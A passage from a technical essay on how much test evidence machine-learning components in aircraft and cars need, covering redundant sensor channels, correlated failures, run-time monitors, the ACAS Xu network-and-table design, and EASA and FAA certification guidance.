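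Clustering has the opposite effect when a system fails only after several errors. Dalla Corte (2026), in *Safety Process for AI-based Application*, a master's thesis written with Leonardo's helicopter division, gives formulas for systems that fail after one excessive error, after several in a row, or after a certain number within a time window. The formulas assume independent errors. Take a system that makes ten decisions a second and fails only after ten consecutive errors, or one second of wrong output. With 36,000 possible starting points per hour, the union bound gives a permitted error rate δ per decision of

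36,000 × δ¹⁰ ≤ 10⁻⁹, so δ ≤ 4.4%

If errors instead always come in runs of exactly ten, every run is a failure, and the permitted rate drops to 2.8 × 10⁻¹³. The two limits differ by a factor of more than a hundred billion, and a test that only counts wrong decisions can't tell which of them applies. Dalla Corte leaves these formulas out of the main method because of their strong assumptions, and recommends analysing how errors correlate over time. (The case for combining separate sensors also depends on independence, but there the question is whether different devices fail together.)

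Hours are convenient for stating a target, but they are a poor unit for sampling this detector because the network detects signs during only a few seconds of taxiing. Most hours of a four-hour flight contain no signs. Doubling the length of each flight would double the recorded hours without adding any tests of the network.

Encounters are a better match, because each one gives the system exactly one chance to confirm or overlook a sign. Whether they are independent depends on how the engineers choose them. If the engineers draw encounters at random from all those the fleet will have, the draws are independent, even though many share an airport or a type of weather. In practice, the engineers are more likely to record every sign on a limited number of flights. The two signs on one flight may share rain, low sun or a dirty lens, so it is safer to count flights. As the table shows, this requires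 no extra flights here, because 7,500 flights contain about 15,000 encounters.

Flights can be dependent too. Flights by the same aircraft share a camera and its mounting, and flights between the same two airports pass the same signs. For a claim about the whole fleet, the engineers need flights spread over aircraft, airports and seasons in roughly the proportions expected in service. At 1.2 seconds each, 15,000 encounters amount to only five hours of video. A test vehicle could record that much at one airport, but it would pass the same few signs thousands of times, so the video would contain little evidence about signs elsewhere.

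## Redundant sensors, monitors and proven fallbacks: lowering what the learned part must show

Counting detections over twelve images gave the sign detector little protection against low sun, because all twelve came through the same lens. A different kind of sensor might still work when the camera fails. Designers can also add a monitor with a simple fallback, or use a network only where they have proved its output correct. They hope each approach will let the whole system meet its failure target while requiring much less of the learned component.

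### Two channels for one target

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) argue for redundant sensors in self-driving cars. All three worked at Mobileye, which develops driver assistance and self-driving systems. They estimate that human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours of driving and assume that society will want machines to be a thousand times safer, which gives a target of about 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per hour.

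Their proposal is best known for Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules for keeping safe distances. A car that follows the rules should never cause an accident as long as it perceives its surroundings correctly. Perception errors can still lead it to cause one, and redundancy is meant to make those errors rare enough.

Suppose a car has two perception channels, one using only cameras and the other using radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Each channel checks for danger separately, and the car brakes if either one detects it, so the car misses a danger only if both channels do. If the misses are independent, their rates multiply, so a target of 10⁻⁹ allows each channel a miss rate δ of about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour.

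By the rule of three, a channel needs about 95,000 hours without a miss to support this rate at 95% confidence. Requiring 95% confidence in both channels together raises this to about 117,000 hours, but the same recordings can be used to test both. A hundred cars driving eight hours a day would record that many hours in five months. Testing the whole system directly to a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour would take three billion hours.

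If a car brakes whenever either channel reports danger, the channels' miss probabilities multiply but their false-alarm rates add, so the car brakes needlessly more often. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (Weast, 2020), written at Intel, treats a false alarm as uncomfortable but harmless if the drivers behind keep their distance. But Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues count it as a possible cause of accidents, since a car that brakes hard at high speed for no reason may be hit from behind.

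They therefore use three subsystems and follow the majority. The car then makes a dangerous mistake only if at least two subsystems make the same kind of error. With three possible pairs and two kinds of error, the failure probability is at most 6δ². Each subsystem can have an error rate of up to 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, and showing this at 95% confidence takes about 232,000 error-free hours. This is consistent with their estimate that around 10⁵ examples are enough, instead of 10⁹.

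### The factor c

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues don't assume complete independence. They allow two subsystems to fail together up to c times as often as independent ones would:

P(both fail) ≤ c × P(first fails) × P(second fails)

The bound for the three subsystems becomes 6cδ². If c is 100, each subsystem has to be ten times as reliable, and the test grows to 2.3 million hours of driving, which is still about a thousandth of the direct test.

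They argue on physical grounds that c is small. Bad weather affects a camera but hardly affects radar, while irrelevant metal objects can cause errors in radar but not in a camera. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but the camera may miss an object, while the lidar may report one that isn't there because its pulses reflect off particles in the air. Since the analysis treats misses and false alarms separately, these two errors don't count as a joint failure. In heavy fog, the affected subsystems would also report danger at high speeds, so the car would slow down.

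This is a reasonable argument for expecting less correlation than between two cameras, but it doesn't give a value for c. Separate tests of the subsystems can't give one either, because they don't measure how often the subsystems fail together.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

The best-known measurement of joint failures comes from software. Some designers had proposed running several independently written programs and taking a majority vote, assuming that different programmers make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* with 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine.

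Each student wrote a program from the same specification, without discussing it with the others. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Every version first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests.

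Six of the programs never failed, and 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of the cases. But more than one program failed on 1,255 cases. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, only about 126 such cases would be expected. Eight programs failed together on two of the 1,255 cases.

The excess was tenfold overall, but it varied widely between pairs. Of the pairs with one program from Virginia and one from Irvine, more than three quarters never failed on the same case. But one Virginia program failed on 323 cases, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. If those two had failed independently, we would expect 0.3 joint failures, so c is about 1,000. Using the Irvine program as a backup would not have prevented any of the Virginia program's failures.

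The shared mistakes came from the task. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. More than one programmer checked whether three points lie on a line by testing for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. When Knight and Leveson asked which parts of the task had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

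Knight and Leveson acknowledge that their experiment has limits. The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had less than a year of experience outside their degrees. The result may not carry over to other applications, and it doesn't mean that several versions never help. Supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of making inaccurate statements about it. Butler and Finelli (1991) report in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that later experiments by other groups also found more joint failures than independence predicts.

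A camera and a radar differ far more than two Pascal programs that read the same numbers, so I expect a smaller c for them. But some cases can still be hard for both. For example, a strip of dark tyre on the road at night may give a camera little contrast and also reflect little radar. If the same people labelled the training data for both channels, the networks may also have learned the same mistakes.

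### One shared cause outweighs the product

A common-cause failure is an event or condition that makes several supposedly independent components fail together. In a car, slush might cover every sensor at once, or a fault in a shared clock might give all the measurements the wrong time. Take the two channels that each miss 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ times per hour, and add one such event every ten million hours:

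10⁻⁹ (separate misses) + 10⁻⁷ (shared cause) ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

The system now fails about a hundred times as often as the target allows, and the shared cause accounts for 99% of the failures. The channel tests would almost certainly not reveal the shared cause, because it has only about a 1% chance of occurring in 117,000 hours.

Ruling out a shared failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour takes 3 × 10⁷ hours of driving at 95% confidence. But the target requires the shared rate to be below 10⁻⁹ per hour, and showing that takes 3 × 10⁹ hours, the same test that the second channel was supposed to make unnecessary.

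Butler and Finelli give a similar example for redundant programs, in which a hundred years of testing would probably show no joint failure even though the true joint rate is a thousand times what independence predicts. They accept independence for physical faults in computers that are shielded from each other and have separate housings and power supplies. The evidence for independence then comes from how engineers built the system, so sampling isn't needed to establish it.

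Channels can also fail together without sharing any part. Suppose 1% of driving is in heavy snow, and each channel misses only in that snow, independently of the other. Each channel still has an average miss rate of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, but its rate in snow is 3.2 × 10⁻³. Both channels then miss in one snowy hour out of 100,000, which is one hour in ten million overall. This is the same joint rate of 10⁻⁷ as with the slush or the faulty clock.

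Engineers who suspect this can test in snow separately. To meet the target there, each channel may miss at most 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ times per snowy hour, and showing this takes about 9,500 hours of driving in snow. As with the sign detector, this works only for conditions someone has thought of, and the channels' misses must also be independent within each condition.

Improving the channels can increase c. If engineers in the slush example remove nine tenths of each channel's separate misses, the product falls to 10⁻¹¹ but the joint rate stays at 10⁻⁷. This raises c from about 100 to about 10,000, so a value measured on an early version is weak evidence of the value for a later one.

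### Mobileye's later design

Mobileye has since organised its system around two channels, one using only cameras and the other only radar and lidar. Its *True Redundancy* describes a separate development car for each channel and a production car that combines both. Each channel builds its own complete model of the surroundings. Mobileye contrasts this with the common practice of merging all the sensor data into one model, which developers can validate only as a whole. It says its approach needs tens of thousands of hours of validation data instead of hundreds of millions.

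The figure depends on a less strict target than the 2017 one. In Mobileye's *The Challenge of Supporting AV at Scale*, chief executive Amnon Shashua estimates that human drivers have one accident with injuries per 50,000 hours. A fleet of 100,000 robotaxis, each driving five hours a day, would then have one such accident every day if it were ten times as safe as people, and one every quarter if it were a thousand times as safe. He considers the latter level of safety the minimum for a business. It corresponds to one accident in 50 million hours, or 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. Two independent channels would each need a miss rate of 1.4 × 10⁻⁴, and supporting that at 95% confidence takes about 21,000 hours.

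Weast does the same calculation with one failure per 10,000 hours in each channel, which gives one joint failure per 100 million hours. He calls this 10,000 times safer than a human driver, but his own figure of 50,000 hours for humans makes it 2,000 times safer.

Shashua compares the two channels to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone, which are unlikely to crash at the same moment. The comparison works for software crashes, but not for events that can disable both phones at once, such as falling into water.

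Mobileye claims only that separating the sensor types increases independence, and it adds variety within each channel. For example, the camera channel detects vehicles both by recognising their appearance and by triangulating between several cameras. These measures should reduce shared errors, but the company's descriptions don't include a measured rate of joint misses or an upper limit on c from some other source.

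More recently, Mobileye has placed less weight on the failure rate alone. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024), in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, call an overall failure rate no worse than the human one necessary but not sufficient. The developer must also eliminate unreasonable risks and be open about which risks it considers unreasonable. At a trade show in 2025, Shashua presented an architecture with a primary system, a guardian and a fallback. According to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation "Now. Next. Beyond"*, the aim is for any failure to involve at least two subsystems. That removes single points of failure, but a common cause could still make several subsystems fail together.

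BMW already sells a car with a related design. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), BMW's Personal Pilot L3 switches to a safe fallback trajectory when the car violates two or more safety constraints, each calculated from a different sensor channel. Even with this redundancy, according to the paper, developers must still build each channel to its original level of integrity.

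### A monitor that can stop the aircraft

A run-time monitor checks another component during operation and switches to a fallback when it detects a problem. Suppose a neural network steers an aircraft along a taxiway, using camera images to estimate its distance from the centre line. A monitor compares the estimate with satellite navigation and stops the aircraft if the two differ too much.

Let δ be the probability that the network makes a dangerous error in an hour, and m the probability that the monitor misses such an error when it happens. Let f be the probability that the fallback fails when the monitor calls on it, and a the number of false alarms per hour. The rate of dangerous failures is then approximately

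δ × m + δ × (1 − m) × f + a × f

The first term covers errors that the monitor misses, the second covers errors that it catches but the brakes fail to contain, and the third covers unnecessary stops that go wrong.

The usual target for a hazardous failure is 10⁻⁷ per hour. If a network had an error rate of 10⁻³ per hour and the fallback were perfect, the monitor could miss one error in 10,000 and the system would still meet the target. The network would then need only about 3,000 hours of testing without a dangerous error, instead of 30 million.

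The monitor's miss probability also needs evidence, though. Showing that m is at most 10⁻⁴ at 95% confidence takes about 30,000 dangerous network errors, all of them caught. If the network makes one every thousand hours, collecting them takes 30 million hours. The numbers match for any split between network and monitor:

(3/m errors) × (1/δ hours per error) = 3/(δ × m) hours

So a monitor reduces the amount of testing only if engineers produce the errors on purpose instead of waiting for them to occur in normal operation. Engineers can quickly feed the monitor 30,000 false position estimates in simulation, but the result applies to the aircraft only if the false estimates resemble the network's real errors.

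Suppose the monitor catches every artificial error but only half of the real ones that occur when the aircraft taxies close to a large building that disturbs the satellite signal. If 2% of the network's dangerous errors happen near such buildings, m is 1%, a hundred times the permitted value. Testing the network would do little to reveal this, because a network with an error rate of 10⁻³ per hour makes only about three dangerous errors in 3,000 hours.

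False alarms can also push the failure rate above the target. With one false alarm every ten hours and a fallback that fails once in 100,000 uses, the third term alone is 10⁻⁶ per hour, ten times the target. Making the monitor more sensitive lowers m but raises a, so this works only with a very dependable fallback.

*SafetyNet* (2021) describes a fallback layer that checks the path proposed by a learned driving planner and replaces it if, for example, the path leaves the road, comes too close to other vehicles or requires impossible steering. In simulation, the layer reduced collisions by 95% and close calls by 40%, while overly passive driving increased by 29.5%. The 95% reduction lowers the collision rate by a factor of 20, but the taxiing example needs a factor of 10,000.

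### Where a monitor is hard to build

Stopping is a good fallback for a taxiing aircraft, which moves slowly and can wait for help, but a car stopped on a motorway is a hazard. An aircraft approaching a runway can usually climb away and try again, but it can't stay in the air indefinitely. The drone at the bridge could try to hover, but it no longer knows its position, which it needs to hold its place in a wind.

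The other difficulty is recognising the error. One kind of monitor looks for inputs that differ from those the developers planned for. Cima and colleagues call this check essential for guaranteeing performance on new data. But a network can also be wrong on familiar inputs, which this monitor does not flag. For camera images, the monitor may itself be a learned model, and then its miss rate needs the same kind of evidence as the network's.

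Another kind of monitor checks the network's output. If the network's task is to spot other aircraft, the monitor can detect a miss only by finding the aircraft that the network overlooked. A monitor that could do this reliably from the same images would be a better detector than the network, so engineers might as well use it instead.

Checking is easier when a rough answer is enough. Satellite navigation may be too imprecise to keep the wheels on a painted line, but it can show that the aircraft is 20 metres from the line. Physics also rules out some estimates. If the estimated position jumps 50 metres in a tenth of a second, the estimate is wrong whatever the image contains, though this test would miss a slow drift.

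*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) combines several of these ideas for automated vehicles. Its main path runs different learned perception models in parallel, and disagreement between them can reveal an error. A separate path perceives the surroundings without AI, and a switch changes which path the vehicle uses. Disagreement doesn't reveal errors that all the models share, so the conventional path has to be good enough to drive on and different enough from the models to detect those errors.

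### A network with a table behind it

Engineers don't need samples if they can check every input the network may receive. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, comes close to this. It uses a few numbers, including the distance and direction of the other aircraft, to choose one of five pieces of advice: no action, a weak or strong left turn, or a weak or strong right turn. Its developers calculated the best advice for a large grid of situations in advance and stored it in a table.

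The table is too large for the computers on many aircraft. *Reluplex* (2017) reports that it takes up more than 2 GB and that 45 small neural networks, totalling less than 3 MB, could replace it. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons, according to *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026). However, the networks only approximate the table, and wrong advice could turn an aircraft towards the one it is trying to avoid.

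*Reluplex* introduced a tool that can prove statements about every input in a given region, for example that the network never recommends a certain turn there. Researchers used it to prove ten such properties of early ACAS Xu networks (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*). But the tool's computing time grows exponentially with network size, and proving ten properties doesn't establish that the network agrees with the table everywhere.

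A design that Damour and co-authors published in 2021 avoids the problem by keeping part of the table. As Christensen and colleagues describe it, the engineers divide the input space into boxes. For each box, they use verification tools to check whether all the advice the network could give there is consistent with the table. If the tools can't confirm this, the engineers store the table's entries for that box. In flight, a simple program uses the stored entries if the current situation falls in one of those boxes, and otherwise uses the network.

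Damour and co-authors tried this on part of the problem, with fixed speeds for both aircraft and a single value for the time remaining, which gave 304,000 boxes. Their two best networks agreed with the table on about 95% and 96% of the boxes. Such a network would be far too unreliable on its own, but here its errors only enlarge the stored part of the table.

Christensen and colleagues use a simpler check. They run the network at every grid point of two open-source systems modelled on early versions of the collision-avoidance software and store the correct advice wherever the network is wrong.

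| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points checked | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Network correct | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Points stored in the table | about 7,500 | about 810,000 |
| Memory for network and table | 4.8 MiB | 223 MiB |

The engineers train the network on the same grid points that they use to check it. They can do this because there are no new cases, whereas in ordinary machine learning it would be a serious mistake because it hides how the network performs on new cases. Once the engineers have checked all the points, the miss rate relative to the table is zero. This result needs no confidence level or exchangeability assumption, and it holds however often each situation occurs in service.

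The memory saving is less convincing than the proof. Christensen and colleagues compare their results with the 4 GiB or more that the real ACAS Xu table would need, but their two systems are much smaller. An array with one byte of advice per grid point would take about 2 MiB for the horizontal system and 35 MiB for the vertical one, less than the network and table combined. They estimate better encoding could reduce the vertical system to 20 MiB. For the full ACAS Xu, they expect about 1.2 billion points in each part of the table, where a network might save more.

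Their "100% correct" guarantee covers only the grid points, and the system treats any real situation as the nearest grid point. In the horizontal system, neighbouring headings are nine degrees apart, so the advice may be for a heading a few degrees off the real one. The boxes of Damour and co-authors also cover everything between the grid points. Neither method can show that the table gives good advice or that the measured distance and direction are right.

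### Why the same proof fails for camera images

A greyscale image of only 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 levels of brightness, can take about 10²⁴⁰⁸² forms, too many to check one by one. That alone wouldn't rule out a proof, because verification tools can check a whole region of inputs at once, as they do for the boxes.

The greater obstacle is that the engineers have nothing to compare a runway-detection network with. For ACAS Xu, the table defines the right answer for every situation on the grid. A runway detector must find the runway whenever the image shows one, but nobody has a mathematical definition of which arrays of pixel values show a runway. A definition that a computer could evaluate would already be a runway detector, and the engineers would then need a network only to save memory or time, as with ACAS Xu.

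Verification tools can prove more limited statements about image networks, for example that the output hardly changes when every pixel changes by at most 1%. But each proof covers only images close to a particular starting image. It helps only if the network's answer for that image is right, so someone has to supply the correct answer for each starting image. Engineers still have to sample to learn how often, in service, the network will receive images far from all the starting images and get them wrong.

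One aircraft can use both kinds of component. A camera network could detect other aircraft and pass their positions to a collision-avoidance network that engineers have checked at every grid point. The collision-avoidance network would need no calibration samples, but it would give the wrong advice whenever the camera network reported a wrong position, and no advice about any aircraft the camera network missed.

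## Aviation guidance for machine learning in Europe and the United States

In recent years, EASA and the FAA have begun to set out what evidence they will accept for machine learning, since they can't demand a complete proof that a camera-based neural network is correct, or three billion failure-free flight hours. EASA wrote general guidance first, while the FAA started with individual projects.

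In March 2024, EASA published Issue 02 of its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. It isn't binding, but the agency can apply it to individual certification projects until formal rules exist. The levels in the title describe how much authority the AI has and are separate from the assurance levels A to E. Level 1 systems assist people, while Level 2 systems can also act automatically, though a person can always intervene. EASA's general standard is that a learned component should pose no more risk than an equivalent conventional system.

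### From a metric to a failure probability

Conventional safety assessments assign failure rates to hardware but, in line with DO-178C, not to software. EASA departs from this for learned components. Objective SA-01 of the concept paper requires applicants to assess how machine learning affects the safety of the system. When the assessment has to be numerical, their performance metrics should give a conservative estimate of the probability of each way the component can fail. On large aeroplanes, applicants don't have to calculate probabilities for minor failure conditions, so this estimate matters only for conditions classed as major or worse.

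EASA gives an example procedure, which in condensed form goes like this:

1. Describe the network's inputs and outputs, and the conventional processing before and after it.
2. List the ways the component can fail and choose metrics that reflect them, with thresholds that would meet the safety objectives.
3. Convert the measured metrics into failure probabilities.
4. Bound how much worse the network could do on new data, and add this to the failure probabilities as a margin.
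5. Work out how the conventional processing changes the result, for example by combining several images.
6. Find the conditions in which errors are concentrated, and restrict the system's use there or change its design.

If the margin in step 4 is too large, applicants can constrain the learning process to get a tighter bound, or change the system's architecture. They then repeat the assessment.

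The airport sign detector gained most of its apparent safety in step 5, by treating twelve similar images as independent. EASA recognizes this risk for redundant components and tells applicants to check that supposedly independent items have uncorrelated errors. The concept paper doesn't give a sample size for this check. As with the car's two perception channels, the check could take as long as testing the pair directly.

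According to a footnote, "relating the notion of probability in AI/ML with safety analyses is challenging" and needs further investigation. This matters because steps 3 and 4 consist of relating the two.

EASA also distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is randomness in the data, such as sensor noise or wrong labels, and applicants have to allow for it in any numerical assessment. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, for example when the training data don't cover part of the operational design domain. EASA deals with epistemic uncertainty through learning assurance, which adapts development assurance to machine learning. Learning assurance is planned, systematic work to find and correct errors in the learning process, so that the component meets its requirements and performs well on new data.

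If nobody recorded any flights at low sun, the drone's low-sun failure is a case of epistemic uncertainty. Such failures take the most samples to rule out. To prevent them, EASA relies mainly on the quality of the development work, and the main numerical safeguard is the generalisation bound.

### How large the margins get

The concept paper describes generalisation bounds as holding "for almost all data sets on average over all inputs", meaning that the average error rate is at most δ with confidence 1 − β. Applicants can derive such a bound from separate evaluation data or from the complexity of the model.

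With separate evaluation data, the choice of formula matters even more here than it did for the sign detector. Even if the network makes no errors on that data, Hoeffding's inequality requires 1.5 million cases to bring the margin down to 10⁻³ at 95% confidence, and 15 billion for 10⁻⁵. The exact binomial calculation requires about 3,000 and 300,000. An applicant who uses Hoeffding's inequality might therefore redesign a system because of a large margin when using the exact calculation would have been enough.

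The complexity approach uses the training data themselves, so it has to allow for the possibility that training selected a bad network that happens to fit those data. Suppose the network has W weights of 8 bits each. Training then chooses among at most 2^(8W) possible networks. Any one network with an error rate above δ gets all n training cases right with a probability of at most (1 − δ)ⁿ. To keep the chance that any such network does so below β, we need

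2^(8W) × (1 − δ)ⁿ ≤ β, or roughly n ≥ (5.5W + ln(1/β)) / δ

Certifying an error rate of 1% from the training data takes about 550 million cases for a network with a million weights, compared with 299 cases from separate evaluation data. Constraining the learning helps, but a network with 10,000 weights would still need about 5.5 million. More refined theories require fewer cases, but even the PAC-Bayes formula that Farid and colleagues used for their drone requires at least 150 times as many as separate data.

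EASA expected a research project called Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP) to refine this part of the guidance. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, describe the project as investigating practical ways to demonstrate quantified bounds. In a paper for a conference of civil aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists the topics MLEAP covered, including generalisation, but gives no figure for how tight the bounds were. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework*, a 2026 study on meeting EASA's objectives, still treats parts of the task as open questions.

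Based on the arithmetic, bounds from separate evaluation data appear tight enough for error rates of around one in a hundred or one in a thousand. Bounds from model complexity are usually too loose even for those rates, at least in this simple form.

### What the cap leaves

At first, EASA will accept only learned components that contain no items at assurance level A or B. It set this limit because it has little operational experience with the guidance and because applicants do not yet have an accepted way to meet some of the harder objectives at the highest levels. It plans to revisit the limit as experience grows.

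The table shows which targets the cap leaves. The last column assumes a hundred aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year.

| Class | Usual assurance level | Target per hour | Failure-free hours at 95% confidence | Within the cap? | Time for a hundred aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | D | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | Yes | 4 days |
| Major | C | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | Yes | 1 year |
| Hazardous | B | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | No | 100 years |
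| Catastrophic | A | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | No | 10,000 years |

The cap excludes the two classes that can't realistically be tested by sampling. A test for a minor condition fits into an ordinary development project. A test for a major one is expensive but conceivable, provided that the network doesn't change during the year, is exercised in every hour of the test, and someone can determine the right answers afterwards. If the network is allocated only a tenth of the failure target in the fault tree, as with the sign detector, the test for a major condition grows to three million hours, or ten years.

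EASA also forbids reducing the assurance level of items within a learned component. Bezzecchi and colleagues read this broadly, to mean that a learned part can't get a lower level because it belongs to a larger system. In conventional designs, engineers can sometimes develop two independent components to a lower level than the function they jointly protect. On the broad reading, a camera network in such a pair would have to keep the function's level, and the cap would exclude it from any function at level A or B. On a narrower reading, a proven fallback could still lower the whole learned component to level C, and the ban would only stop the items inside it from going lower. Whether redundancy can reduce the level required of a network depends on which reading EASA applies.

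### Searching the operating domain for gaps

EASA also wants evidence that the operational design domain contains no safety gaps, because an average can hide weak regions. One method it suggests is to divide the domain into many small boxes and check the amount of data and the network's stability in each. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) calls this a significant engineering hurdle when the domain has many dimensions.

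Dividing each of ten parameters, such as visibility, sun angle and distance, into only three ranges gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 boxes. Showing a miss rate below 1% at 95% confidence in each box separately takes 299 cases per box, or 17.7 million in total. Twenty parameters give about 3.5 billion boxes, and most projects couldn't collect even one image for each.

Engineers can leave out combinations that never occur and use coarser boxes for parameters that hardly matter, but they have to justify these choices.

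Developers train a neural network on powerful computers and then convert it to run on the smaller ones on board the aircraft. The conversion can change the network's outputs slightly, so EASA asks for performance evaluations of both the trained model and the converted one. An error bound from conformal prediction is valid for the converted network only if the engineers scored their calibration samples with that network or showed that conversion doesn't increase the errors.

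### What monitoring in service can detect

Two further objectives concern operation after approval. SA-02 requires applicants to decide which data to record in service, and SA-03 requires them to set metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods. The purpose is to detect shrinking safety margins and check that the design assumptions still hold.

Suppose a network's failure is classified as a major condition, with a target failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, and the fleet flies 300,000 hours a year. A network that just meets the target fails three times a year on average. If the operators investigate whenever seven or more failures occur in a year, they have about a 3% chance of a false alarm each year. Within a year, they would detect a fivefold increase in the failure rate with 99% probability, but a doubling with only 39% probability.

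For a hazardous condition, the same fleet would have one failure in 33 years at the target rate. Even at ten times that rate, the first failure would take more than three years on average to occur, and it could seriously injure people. Monitoring can therefore reasonably supplement testing at levels C and D, where a few failures are tolerable, but it is too late for failures that must never happen, because it detects them only after they occur.

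Someone also has to notice the failures, and if the sign detector overlooks a No Entry sign that the pilots see themselves, the event may not be recorded. It is easier to check whether operating conditions have changed, for example whether more flights now land when the sun is low, because this doesn't require knowing the right answer for each image. EASA includes such shifts in what should be monitored.

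### The 2025 proposal and the 2026 draft

On 10 November 2025, EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. The proposal responds to the European Union's AI Act and sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, it covers Levels 1 and 2, and a second proposal was due in 2026 to connect the general framework to the rules for each area of aviation.

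The proposal keeps a limit on criticality. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as "initially limiting the criticality level of AI systems", though EASA doesn't name the excluded levels in that statement. Safety-related systems are not allowed to learn during operation. Developers have to retrain them offline and introduce each new version through a controlled change process. This suits statistical testing, because test results from one version provide little evidence about a network that keeps changing.

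EASA told Halldale that organisations will have to verify performance and robustness, define measurable performance indicators, and detect deviations in service, so in-service monitoring remains a central requirement. Unlike SA-01, the statement doesn't mention a conservative estimate of failure probability. But it is a short summary for a trade publication, so the omission is weak evidence that EASA has dropped the estimate.

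The second proposal had not appeared by 10 September 2026. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported that the comment period for the first had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses.

In June 2026, EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper for comment. According to its announcement (EASA, 2026), the proposal adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit knowledge. It also adds Level 3, under which a system may operate with a person present only remotely or not at all. The announcement doesn't mention the cap on assurance levels.

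A personal blog post, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), describes the draft's opening chapters in more detail. By this account, EASA proposes to reduce the required assurance level by one step for a system shown to make operations safer overall. The reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions, and an EASA board would decide each case. This would be a clear change of direction from Issue 02. It might let a system that would normally need level B qualify at level C, although the post doesn't explain how the reduction relates to the cap. Strict criticality limits would still apply to ready-made models such as large language models.

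A lower assurance level would reduce the development work but not change the required failure rate. A system whose failure is hazardous would still need a failure rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour.

According to mefby, the draft would also allow systems to run in "shadow operations" to gather real-world data. If this means running on ordinary flights without influencing them, a hundred aircraft could collect the 300,000 hours for a major condition in a year, at little risk. A retrained version would normally have to start again from zero, but if the system only observes, the developers could run the new version on the stored recordings. They would need to keep those recordings separate from the training data, and if they used them to choose between versions, they would have to correct for having compared several candidates.

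### The FAA's first neural network

The FAA published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues' summary, the agency wants to use existing methods unless they are clearly insufficient, to start by approving only networks that stop learning before they enter service, and to begin with less critical uses, such as advisory functions at level D. The roadmap doesn't set detailed certification rules. Applicants agree on the evidence with the FAA case by case and record the agreement in an "issue paper".

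The first example is a function that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, developed by Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works. A small neural network replaces a conventional algorithm that takes a lot of computing time. The function is at level D because the pilot makes the decision. Collins described the network, the conditions it is meant for, its training data and its test results, and the FAA approved an issue paper that sets out how such evidence can satisfy the rules.

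This case avoids the hardest part of the sampling problem because Collins already had an algorithm for the task. It could presumably compute the right answer for as many inputs as it liked, much as the developers of ACAS Xu could look theirs up in a table. A few million calibration samples would require only computing time. The engineers would still need inputs that resemble those in service, but they wouldn't have to collect them in flight or label them by hand. A runway detector has no such reference algorithm, so the approval is a useful precedent for the paperwork but offers little guidance on how to show a low failure rate for a neural network that processes camera images.

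In meetings with industry, the FAA has also described what it wants to know about any trained model, including its expected error on new data (with a stated level of confidence), its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and its behavior outside the intended conditions. The FAA also wants data that cover the whole range of valid inputs. Applicants would set requirements for each of these and show that the deployed system meets them.

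A calibration-conditional guarantee provides something close to an expected error with a level of confidence. For instance, a conformal bound on the altitude error might hold for 99.9% of new inputs with 95% confidence. But the FAA's list doesn't include a maximum error for a given failure condition, and the same guarantee needs the same number of samples regardless of which agency requires it.

### A joint standard for levels C and D

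For conventional software, both agencies accept the same guideline, DO-178C, so that a manufacturer doesn't have to certify a product in two different ways. A joint group from the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE is writing a counterpart for machine learning, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States.

The draft defines a W-shaped development process. In the first V, developers specify the learned component, manage its data, and train and verify the model. In the second, they implement the model on board and verify it as part of the system. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the first edition will cover only levels C and D, because the group has not agreed on guidance for A and B. This limit matches EASA's cap, and it comes from an international group that includes the regulators.

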